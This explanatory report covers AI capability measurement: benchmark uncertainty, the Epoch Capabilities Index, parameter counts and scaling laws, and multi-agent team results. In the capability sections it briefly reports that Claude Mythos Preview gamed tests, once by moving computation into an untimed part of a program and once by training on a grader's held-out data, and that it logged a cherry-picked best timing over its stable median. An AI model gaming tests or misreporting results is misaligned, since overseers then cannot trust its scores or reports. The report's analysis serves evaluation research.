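# Measuring AI capability: component counts, independent evaluation and reporting standards

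## What a capability claim says and who checks it

Capability evaluation measures what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Most of the systems covered here run on a large language model, a network that engineers first train to predict text and then train further to answer questions, write code or carry out tasks on a computer. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. A company that releases a model nearly always makes claims about its capability. Sometimes the claim is based on a count, such as the number of parameters, the amount of computing power or the number of copies that work together. More often it is based on a score from a test that the company ran itself.

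Customers, investors and governments rely on capability claims, and AI companies may soon rely on one another's. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed that companies adopt common limits on their models, based partly on how well the models predict text, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied for the rival company Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, giving the company's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. Such an arrangement probably won't last unless outsiders can check the numbers.

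### What a score belongs to

Evaluators use "capability" to mean what a system can do under stated conditions. Those conditions include the tasks, the rule for scoring answers, the harness and the budget. The harness is the software that feeds the model tasks, gives it tools and a memory, and may let it retry. The budget limits time, money, attempts or tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes). Nobody can test a model on its own, so a score measures the whole combination, and changing the harness or budget alone can change the score substantially. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, staff found a bug in the company's own setup that limited the text a model could take in at once to 200,000 tokens, even for models that could handle a million. They had to rerun the previous model's tests.

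Changing the scoring rule can reorder a ranking even when the models stay the same. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had safeguards that refused some prompts, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer those instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares how outside testers handled this. Fable 5 ranked highest on the questions it answered alone and stayed at or near the top with Opus 4.8 filling in. Its standing dropped significantly where testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. No single ranking is the true one, but the score with Opus 4.8 filling in suits customers, because they get both models. The score on questions that Fable 5 answered alone leaves out those that set off the safeguards, which are unlikely to be a random sample.

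A model is the trained network, and a system is that model together with its tools, instructions, memory and safeguards. The difference matters for the two products in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Mythos goes to organizations that apply for access. A hacking test on Fable would therefore measure its safeguards as well as the model's skill. For the previous version, Anthropic published a report on the model and its tests, the *System Card* (2026), which assesses the risk of Mythos. That choice makes sense if the worry is what the network could do once someone gets past the safeguards.

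Even a product name may not identify a single model. After Mythos Preview came out, people disagreed over whether it was notably better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, found that two versions shared the name, an early internal one and a much stronger one from April, which may partly explain the disagreement.

Capability also differs from tendency, which is what a system does when it has a choice. A model that refuses a task may be able to do it. A model can also earn a high score in ways that reveal little about the ability being tested, which evaluators call reward hacking. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview found two shortcuts that the company had not seen in those tests before. In a test of how much it could speed up language model training, it moved the computation into an untimed part of the program. In a forecasting task, it found the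 data the grader used for the final test and trained on it. Anthropic dropped the affected trials from the scores and had people check every trial with a top score.

Low scores also need care, because they show only what testers managed to get out of the system, a process evaluators call elicitation. With more effort, testers might get more. Outside testers gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, rediscovered two. Anthropic treats the result as a lower bound because the testers had so little time.

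### How uncertain a benchmark score is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and its score is usually the percentage that the system gets right. Few people care about those particular tasks for their own sake. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar questions, and the score as an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool. When each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error, meaning the typical size of the estimate's miss, is

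$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the share of right answers and $n$ the number of questions. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score.

If a model gets 80% on 50 questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 50} \approx 0.057$, or 5.7 percentage points. The margin is therefore about 11 points either way, so the model's score on the whole pool could plausibly lie between 69% and 91%. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so it takes 200 questions to halve it and 5,000 to bring it down to about one point. The formula is an approximation and becomes unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. For a model that gets 50 out of 50, it gives a standard error of zero, although a model with a true rate of 94% would get all 50 right about one time in twenty.

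Another assumption, often false, is that the questions are independent. Reading tests include several questions about one passage, and the mathematics benchmark MGSM repeats the same problems in many languages, so a model that gets one question wrong will probably get related ones wrong too. Miller recomputed the standard errors for Anthropic models to account for these groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading benchmark, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM it nearly doubled, and on RACE-H, another reading test, it grew by only a tenth.

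Comparisons are harder still, because both scores are uncertain. If two models each score near 80% on 50 questions, the gap between them has a margin of about 16 points. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question when they have taken the same test. Models tend to miss the same questions, and that shared variation cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between their answers, the margin on the gap falls to 11 points. Miller gives an invented example in which one model beats another on two benchmarks out of three, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and loses the third by 2.5, but only the loss is statistically significant. *evalci* (2026), a paper that introduces software for these calculations, re-analyzes a public comparison of models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbors in the ranking are not significant.

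Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same model can score differently on a second run. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this variation. In one of Miller's examples, two answers per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of repeats could cut it by more than two thirds in that example, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Picking the best run makes noise look like progress. Mythos Preview did this during its work at Anthropic. After it had finished speeding up a program, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of identical code, and logged 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its notes recorded a stable median near 7.58.

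A confidence interval accounts for random variation in the sampled questions and answers, but not for a bug in the harness, an error in the answer key or a test that leaked into the training data.

### How an index joins many benchmarks

Benchmarks wear out. Within a few years, sometimes months, the best models get nearly everything right, and a new model may never take the tests on which people judged an old one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on one scale with a formula that resembles those behind standardized school tests:

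$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the ability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope reflects how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep and scores rise quickly as ability passes that level.

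The paper estimates that WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, has difficulty 0 and slope 1. It puts GPT-4's ability at 1.60 and GPT-5's, on its high setting, at 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%, a modest gap between models more than two years apart. On an imaginary benchmark with difficulty 2.5 and slope 5, the same abilities would give scores of about 1% and 68%. Each benchmark separates models only at abilities where its curve is steep, but a chain of overlapping benchmarks can cover the whole range.

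Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and used a computer to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them. More than one solution fits equally well, because adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling every slope while halving every ability and difficulty. They therefore fixed the scale using the WinoGrande benchmark. The public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), uses two models instead, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in Epoch AI's published table. The zero point is arbitrary, so a score of 174 does not mean that a model is 16% more capable than one at 150.

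Claude Fable 5.2 holds the current record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), having scored 174 in November 2026, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Smaller gaps may not show which model is more capable. Epoch AI's earlier table has Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, each with a 90% interval about six points wide. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer way of calculating the index that allows direct comparisons between models. By that method, Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

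The index's main weakness is its assumption that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues concede is false. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its ability predicted. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Some of the data also come from outside sources that tested different models with different harnesses. Perfect scores are another problem because a logistic curve approaches 100% without reaching it. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) argues that the treatment of these scores affects the new version's results.

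Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, built from Epoch AI's implementation. It draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. The method is the same, but few models and tests link the internal results to the public ones, so Anthropic warns that the two indices are not directly comparable. Anthropic names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could have given Mythos Preview a higher or lower score. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for that model, so few helped measure its ability precisely. Anthropic also used the index to estimate how much faster its models had recently been improving. The estimates ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where the analysts placed the break between the earlier and recent periods. Outsiders can apply the method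 to public scores but cannot recompute Anthropic's figures.

### Who does the checking

Developers, who know their models best and have the most to gain from a good result, test them first. Several kinds of outsiders check their work. Independent research organizations, most of them nonprofits, include METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies AI agents and the risks they pose; Apollo Research, best known for testing whether models deceive the people who oversee them; and Epoch AI. Government bodies include the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal standards agency NIST. Academics write many of the benchmarks and study whether those benchmarks measure what they should.

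Some outside evaluators have ties to AI developers. METR discloses that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and tokens to run them. Google DeepMind paid for the paper behind the ECI, and two of the paper's five authors work there. These ties don't discredit the work, but readers should know about them. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that few organizations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update on public models, says that assessment is also getting harder.

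Suppose a company announces a score of 80% on a coding test. Anyone who wants to check it needs to know which system took the test, under what conditions, what the result and its uncertainty were, and who is vouching for them. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests commercial models, describes the system and conditions well in its page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The page specifies the maximum effort setting with the default fallback model, and gives a score of 65 on the company's index. It also reports that the test used 275 million output tokens and that each task took 44 minutes and cost $26.54. The Frontier Model Forum says that repeating a test also requires a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rubrics, which outsiders often struggle to get. Researchers have begun to write reporting checklists based on these needs.

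Whose word to rely on is the hardest question to settle, because developers set conditions on access. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations of Fable 5 because Anthropic's data-retention rules would have exposed the foundation's private questions. METR had access inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so on those points readers have to rely on METR's judgment and have little means of testing it.

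## What parameter counts predict and what they miss

A parameter count looks like the easiest capability claim to check. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the parameters, and count them, and the result doesn't depend on a harness, a budget or a scoring rule. The count predicts how much memory the model will need and, roughly, how many obscure facts it will recall, but it is much worse at predicting how well the model will do on a hard problem.

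### Total and active parameters

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, which multiplies the number passing along it, and most units also add a constant called a bias. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, define the parameter count as the total number of weights and biases that training can adjust. A layer that connects each of 1,000 inputs to each of 1,000 outputs has a million weights and 1,000 biases, or 1,001,000 parameters.

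In a dense model, every token uses all the layers' parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many separate blocks called experts, and a small component called a router chooses a few of them for each token. A model with 10 billion parameters that every token uses, plus 64 experts of 10 billion each, has 650 billion parameters in total. If the router chooses two experts at a time, only 30 billion parameters are active for any one token. The total count determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count determines most of the computation per token. A developer could truthfully describe this model as larger or smaller than a dense one with 100 billion parameters, depending on which count they used.

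### How loss depends on size and data

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. To learn how it varies with size, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the results:

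$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because natural text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is that from limited training. The other letters are fitted constants.

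Adding parameters shrinks only the second term. If $\alpha$ were one third, making the model eight times as large would halve that term. But the loss could never fall below $E + B/D^{\beta}$ unless the developer also trained the model on more text.

Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computing power, a developer who doubles the model's size has to halve the data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow at about the same rate, so a developer with four times the computing power should train a model twice as large on twice as much text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and others had instead recommended using ten times the computing power to train a model with 5.5 times the parameters on only 1.8 times the tokens. They had used one training schedule for runs of every length, which made shorter runs look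 worse than they could have been. Meanwhile, developers had built larger and larger models and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

DeepMind's Gopher was one of these. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, with the same amount of computation.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
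| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 1 | 20 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |

Chinchilla also beat MT-NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters, on three of the four common-sense tests for which both had scores. The comparison with Gopher is imperfect because the team also changed the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, the method for splitting text into tokens and the mix of training data. The new algorithm alone lowered the loss, so some of Chinchilla's gain came from better methods. Chinchilla and Gopher were also the only two comparable runs at that scale.

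Later work found mistakes in the paper but did not overturn its main conclusion. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the paper's plots and found that the published constants fit the data badly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the errors worse. Confidence intervals as narrow as the published ones would have required over 600,000 training runs, but the team probably ran fewer than 500. The refitted formula agreed with the paper's two other methods. The paper's parameter counts were also open to question. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) compares the reported counts with those from a standard formula and from another formula that nearly reproduces the reported figures. The key results hold for all three sets of counts. The approach is still widely used, and *Ambiguous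 Fits* (2026) applies it to formulas with more inputs than size and data.

The formula's constants describe one family of networks, trained in one way on one kind of text. A different architecture, better data or a better training method can change them, so two companies' parameter counts aren't enough to predict which model has the lower loss. The formula also doesn't distinguish total from active parameters. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) derives scaling laws from the structure of the data, using a model's independent degrees of freedom in place of its parameters. Brill leaves open how to convert between the two, which may depend on the architecture.

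Chinchilla's ratio of twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. Smaller models are cheaper to run, however, so developers now train them far past that ratio, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Two models of the same size may therefore have been trained on very different amounts of text. Loss is also only a partial measure of capability.

### The Densing Law

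If training methods improve, a given score should require fewer parameters over time. A group at Tsinghua University tried to measure how quickly this happens and named the trend the Densing Law. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* describes the method. The group first trained a series of reference models and worked out how performance rises with size within that series. For any other model $M$, they then found the size at which a reference model would perform equally well. This is its effective parameter size, $N_{\text{eff}}$. Capability density is the ratio of effective to actual size:

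$$\rho(M) = \frac{N_{\text{eff}}(M)}{N(M)}$$

A model with 4 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 12 billion has a density of 3. Across 51 open models released between February 2023 and April 2025, the highest density doubled about every 3.5 months. If $N_0$ parameters are enough for some score today, the number needed $t$ months later is

$$N(t) = N_0 \cdot 2^{-t/3.5}$$

At this rate, density doubles four times in fourteen months, which cuts the number of parameters needed for a given score sixteenfold, for example from 160 billion to 10 billion. The rate applies to the densest model available at each date, so a typical new model may lag well behind it.

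Published benchmark scores support the general trend. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), a paper mainly about factual recall, collected developers' own scores for open models and estimated their monthly rise at a fixed model size. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores rose about 2 points a month across 30 models. The rise was 0.8 points on MMLU-Pro and 0.6 on the older MMLU. At the GPQA Diamond rate, a model would score about 24 points higher than one of the same size released a year earlier. Some of that gain could come from test questions leaking into training data.

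The exact doubling time deserves less trust. In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a re-analysis of Li's paper, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) also criticize the Densing Law because the Tsinghua group calibrated density with very small models of its own and did not control for some obvious alternative explanations. One is that developers have been using ever more computing power to train small models. Meta trained its first Llama models on up to 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. The resulting gains are real progress per parameter, which is what density measures, but progress per unit of computing power could be much slower. The distinction hardly matters for comparing models by size, because models from 2023 and 2025 with the same parameter count have very different scores either way.

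### The argument against counts

The general case against counts does not need a precise doubling time. It has three premises:

1. Capability is a property of behavior.
2. Systems with the same count can behave differently.
3. A count can go up while behavior stays the same.

If these are true, a parameter count cannot establish that a system has a capability, and a higher count cannot establish that it has gained one. The same reasoning applies to counts of other components, such as agents.

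A model may have abilities that it does not show, which is a possible objection to defining capability by behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 is a likely case in Li's data. It answered only 51.1% of the factual questions correctly, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered 72.6%. On one of the harder groups of questions, the newer model refused 85% of the time and the older one 15%. Sonnet 4 may well have stored most of the same facts, but the evidence would have to come from more behavior, such as correct answers to a different prompt or after some further training. Its parameter count would be the same whether or not it had stored them.

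Systems with the same parameter count can behave differently. An untrained network produces gibberish, though it has as many parameters as the same network after training. Behavior can differ even when every parameter is identical. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, can answer directly or reason in writing first. On the second most obscure group of Li's questions, it scored 16.5% when answering directly and 46.4% when reasoning.

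Mixture-of-experts models make it simple to raise a count without changing behavior. The output of an expert layer for an input $x$ is a weighted sum:

$$y(x) = \sum_i g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

$E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i(x)$ is the weight the router assigns to that expert, which is zero if the router does not choose it. If an engineer adds an expert whose weight is zero for every possible input, the model gains billions of parameters but its outputs stay the same. An engineer can also add parameters to a dense network without changing its outputs, by copying a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies so that the next layer receives the same total as before.

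Developers have no reason to pay for memory to hold idle experts, and in practice training puts most experts to use. The premise of idle experts therefore has little bearing on the models now on sale, and the practical case against counts rests mostly on the wide differences between models of equal size. Idle experts would matter more if customers or governments began to reward high counts, because developers could add them cheaply. Laws that rely on a count tend to use training compute, which at least costs money to increase.

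Parameter counts still have some value as evidence. A teacher who knows only a child's age can make a decent guess at how well the child reads, even though age does not determine reading ability. How good a guess one can make from a model's size depends on what one wants to predict.

### What size still predicts

Before reasoning models arrived, size was a moderately good predictor of general performance. Ilić and Gignac analyzed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests, using data from a public repository. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the rest, and a single general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores. Among the 577 models in their analysis of size, parameter count correlated with that factor at 0.54. They reported that size explained approximately 25% of the variance, although squaring the correlation gives 29%. Performance rose most steeply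 up to about 10 billion parameters and more gradually after that. Half of these models had fewer than 7.3 billion parameters, so the relationship may be different for the largest ones. Ilić and Gignac lacked figures on training data for most models, so they could not tell how much of the remaining variation came from differences in training data.

The general factor may have weakened since then. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) covers 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and measures how much of the variation on four benchmarks lies along a single dimension. The share peaked at 92% in 2023–2024 and fell to 64% as reasoning-specialized models appeared. If abilities now vary more independently, no single number, including a parameter count, is likely to predict all of them well.

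Parameter counts are best at predicting factual recall. A model can work out the answer to an arithmetic problem, but it has to store a fact such as the year a particular museum was founded. A year between 1500 and 2025 takes about nine bits, and earlier experiments suggest that networks store two to four bits per parameter. Better training methods can't remove the need to store these facts, so a model that recalls more of them should need more parameters.

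Li tested the idea with 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. Some asked for founding years, and others asked for a named computer scientist's subfield along with one paper, system, institution or co-author. An automated check removed 89 questions, mostly because several people or places shared a name, leaving 1,311. The main analysis covers 93 open models from 19 developers, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 15.9 percentage points to the score, and the logarithm of size explained 91% of the variance in scores.

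This figure is not directly comparable with Ilić and Gignac's 25%, because Li's largest model has almost 12,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, and a wide range raises the variance explained by any real relationship. Within the 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variance and active parameters 41%. This would be expected if the facts are spread over all the experts, including those not used for a given token. But as Sturb and LawrenceC point out, active counts fall in a narrow range, which lowers the variance they explain. In the first version of Li's data, size estimates from active counts were typically off by a factor of 1.69 and those from total counts by 1.49, which is not a large difference.

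Li also looked for improvement over time among 100 open models with known release dates. If density for facts doubled every 3.5 months, scores at a fixed size would rise by about 1.3 points a month. The estimated rise was 0.13 points, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so it was not statistically significant. Sturb and LawrenceC tried to overturn the same finding in the first version, but it held when they adjusted for differences between developers, when they left out models that had helped to sort the questions, and when they changed the scoring. The result shows that the Densing Law does not extend to rare facts. Li calls it a falsification of the law, which goes too far because the Tsinghua group's claim about performance on other benchmarks could still be right.

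Factual recall is one ability for which a larger parameter count has meant roughly the same thing for years. What a model can recall matters less once it has a search engine, since a small model can look up facts it has not stored. Even without tools, some models recall far more or less than the trend predicts. Judged by their answers, Nvidia's Nemotron-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, would have about 490 billion, and Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, would have about 18 billion.

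### Estimating sizes that companies keep secret

Most leading developers do not disclose how large their models are, so Li estimates a closed model's size from its score on the questions. To test this method, Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from a line fitted to the others. The typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of the estimates were within a factor of three. For closed models, the 90% interval spans a factor of about 3.2 in either direction. The estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 (1.5 to 15.1 trillion) and 3.5 trillion for Claude Fable 5 (1.1 to 11.2 trillion). The real uncertainty is greater for models this large, because only a couple of the open models used to fit the line have about a trillion parameters or more.

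The first version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, a figure that spread widely on social media. Sturb and LawrenceC reran the code and found two main problems. First, Li had subtracted points for wrong answers, but the code then raised any negative score for a level to zero, although the paper said it did not. This inflated the scores of small models, which guess a lot, and so exaggerated the size that a high score seemed to require. Second, they flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, with an interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They took the drop as a sign that the method is too sensitive to small choices, and did not offer the new estimate as the true size.

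Li agreed, and replied with ten estimates for GPT-5.5, ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, under different scoring rules and choices of open models. Two rules that explained 88% and 92% of the variance gave 3.1 and 8.3 trillion, so how well a rule fits the open models doesn't settle which one to use. Li conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models, and the revised version drops the penalty for wrong answers and reports intervals.

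The drawback of dropping the penalty is that a refusal now counts the same as not knowing the answer. Without written reasoning, the estimates are about 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, 538 billion for Opus 4.7 and 236 billion for Opus 4.8, a drop of more than four fifths in two releases. Li attributes the drop to the later models refusing far more often, and treats the estimates for those models as lower bounds.

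## Why adding agents does not reliably add capability

Developers also describe systems by the number of agents in them. An agent is a language model running in a loop. It reads a task, takes an action such as a web search, reads the result and continues. A multi-agent system runs several of these loops and usually passes messages between them. The number of agents is even less informative than a parameter count, partly because no fixed rule defines what counts as one agent. A large number sounds impressive because more agents can mean more attempts, more checking and more work done at once.

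### What counts as one agent

Many multi-agent systems run on a single model. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) defines homogeneous workflows as those whose agents share one model and differ only in their instructions, tools and place in the workflow. One agent can simulate the whole group in a long conversation. If a program calls a model ten times to plan, search, draft and check a report, its developer could truthfully describe it as one agent that makes ten calls, as ten agents or as a system with four modules. The agent count can therefore rise without any change in behavior, as the expert count can when a mixture-of-experts model gains idle experts.

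*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) offers a clearer test of teamwork, which is whether any call receives output from a separate line of work. If none does, the extra calls only provide more samples or longer thinking. A developer who credits teamwork for a result should therefore show that the team outperforms those simpler methods with the same amount of computation.

### Voting, chains and checking

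Suppose 11 agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability $p$, and their errors are independent. The majority is right with probability

$$P = \sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{11-k}$$

If agents answer independently and each is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right about 75% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right about 25% of the time, because voting amplifies whichever answer the agents tend to give. If the agents are identical copies that always agree, the vote is no more accurate than a single agent.

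Voting can lower accuracy even when agents are right more than half the time on average. Suppose each agent is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the others, for an average of 60%. The majority gets almost all of the first half right but only about 8% of the second, so the overall score falls to 54%.

When agents work in series, one failure can ruin everything after it. If each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time and nothing corrects mistakes, the chain succeeds $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$ of the time. Dividing a job among more agents adds steps, so it helps only if each step becomes more reliable.

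A reliable checker raises the success rate in both calculations. If 11 independent agents are each right 40% of the time, at least one is right 99.6% of the time, and a perfect checker would identify the correct answer. In the chain, a perfect checker and one retry per step would raise the success rate from 36% to 95%. Readers cannot tell from the number of agents whether a system has a reliable checker or how independent the agents' errors are.

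### A controlled comparison of teams

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, three agents work alone and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. A centralized team has an orchestrator, an extra agent that assigns work to the other three and checks it. In a decentralized team, three agents debate for three rounds. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct discussion between agents. The paper's third version covers 260 configurations, up from 180, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks.

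| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Change with centralized team | Change with independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analyst questions) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
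| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score. On Finance Agent, for example, the single agent scored 34.9% and the centralized team scored 63.1%. The average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%.

Judging from the logs, the results seem to differ so much because some tasks are easier to divide than others. A finance question divides well because one agent can read the news, another can read the company's filings, and a third can assess the effect on operations. But crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting needed doing. The team used much of its budget on messages.

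Kim and colleagues describe the computing budgets as matched, but the settings they list allowed a single agent at most 10 iterations and a centralized team's three workers a combined 45. Some of the gain on finance may therefore come from extra iterations. The higher limit also makes the teams' losses on planning more striking.

The paper's error amplification figures are 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralized ones. They estimate, from the tokens in the logs, how much extra work coordination failures cause. They don't mean that an independent team fails 17 times as often as a single agent, which would be impossible on any task that a single agent fails more than 6% of the time. Measured by failed tasks, the ratio is only about 1.1 to 1.3.

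Kim and colleagues also conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. That threshold fits 94% of the 16 model-benchmark pairs on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker than they suggest. The threshold depends on extra agents helping less on tasks that a single agent already does well, and that effect is no longer significant (p = 0.105) after they allow for having only six benchmarks. The result that remains significant (p = 0.004) is that scores are higher on those tasks. On Workbench, decentralized teams still gained 5.6%, although a single agent scored 62.9%.

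The number of agents had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.487), but the main experiment used only one to four, so this is weak evidence about large teams. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's decentralized teams peaked with fewer.

### How teams fail

Cemri and colleagues ran seven popular multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) and found that the gains over a single agent were often minimal, according to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026). They identified 14 kinds of failure. About 42% of the failures came from the specification or design, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. Another 37% came from agents working at cross-purposes or not sharing what they knew, and the rest came from poor checking or stopping too early. Better prompts were not enough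 to fix these failures.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined 3,211 failed runs and found that many of the errors emerged after the agents first saw one another's answers. Agents settled on an answer too soon or dropped a correct one that only a minority held. This is one way agents lose the independence that makes a vote useful. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often discussion corrects a wrong answer.

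### Comparisons at equal budgets

A debate among $K$ agents over $T$ rounds takes $KT$ calls, and the agents must also read one another's messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates how many separate answers the same tokens would buy:

$$k = KT + (T-1)\,K\,(K-1)\,r$$

Here $r$ is the answer's share of one sample's tokens, and the prompt makes up the rest. With five agents, three rounds and $r = 0.2$, the debate uses 23 times as many tokens as one sample from one agent, so comparing the two gives the debate a large advantage in computation.

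Whether a team of agents appears better can depend on what it is compared with. In one set of published results that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-analyzed, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time. A vote among five answers, with no discussion, reached 74.7%. Across nine studies, a team beat a single answer in 123 cases where it could also be compared with several samples. In 53 of those cases, the team had no advantage over the several samples. Six of the nine studies were skeptical audits, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

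Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran an experiment with a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. Debate scored 56.7% on 250 exam questions, and a vote among 16 samples scored 58.1% with fewer tokens. The gap is too small to show that voting is better. But the debaters all agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate samples.

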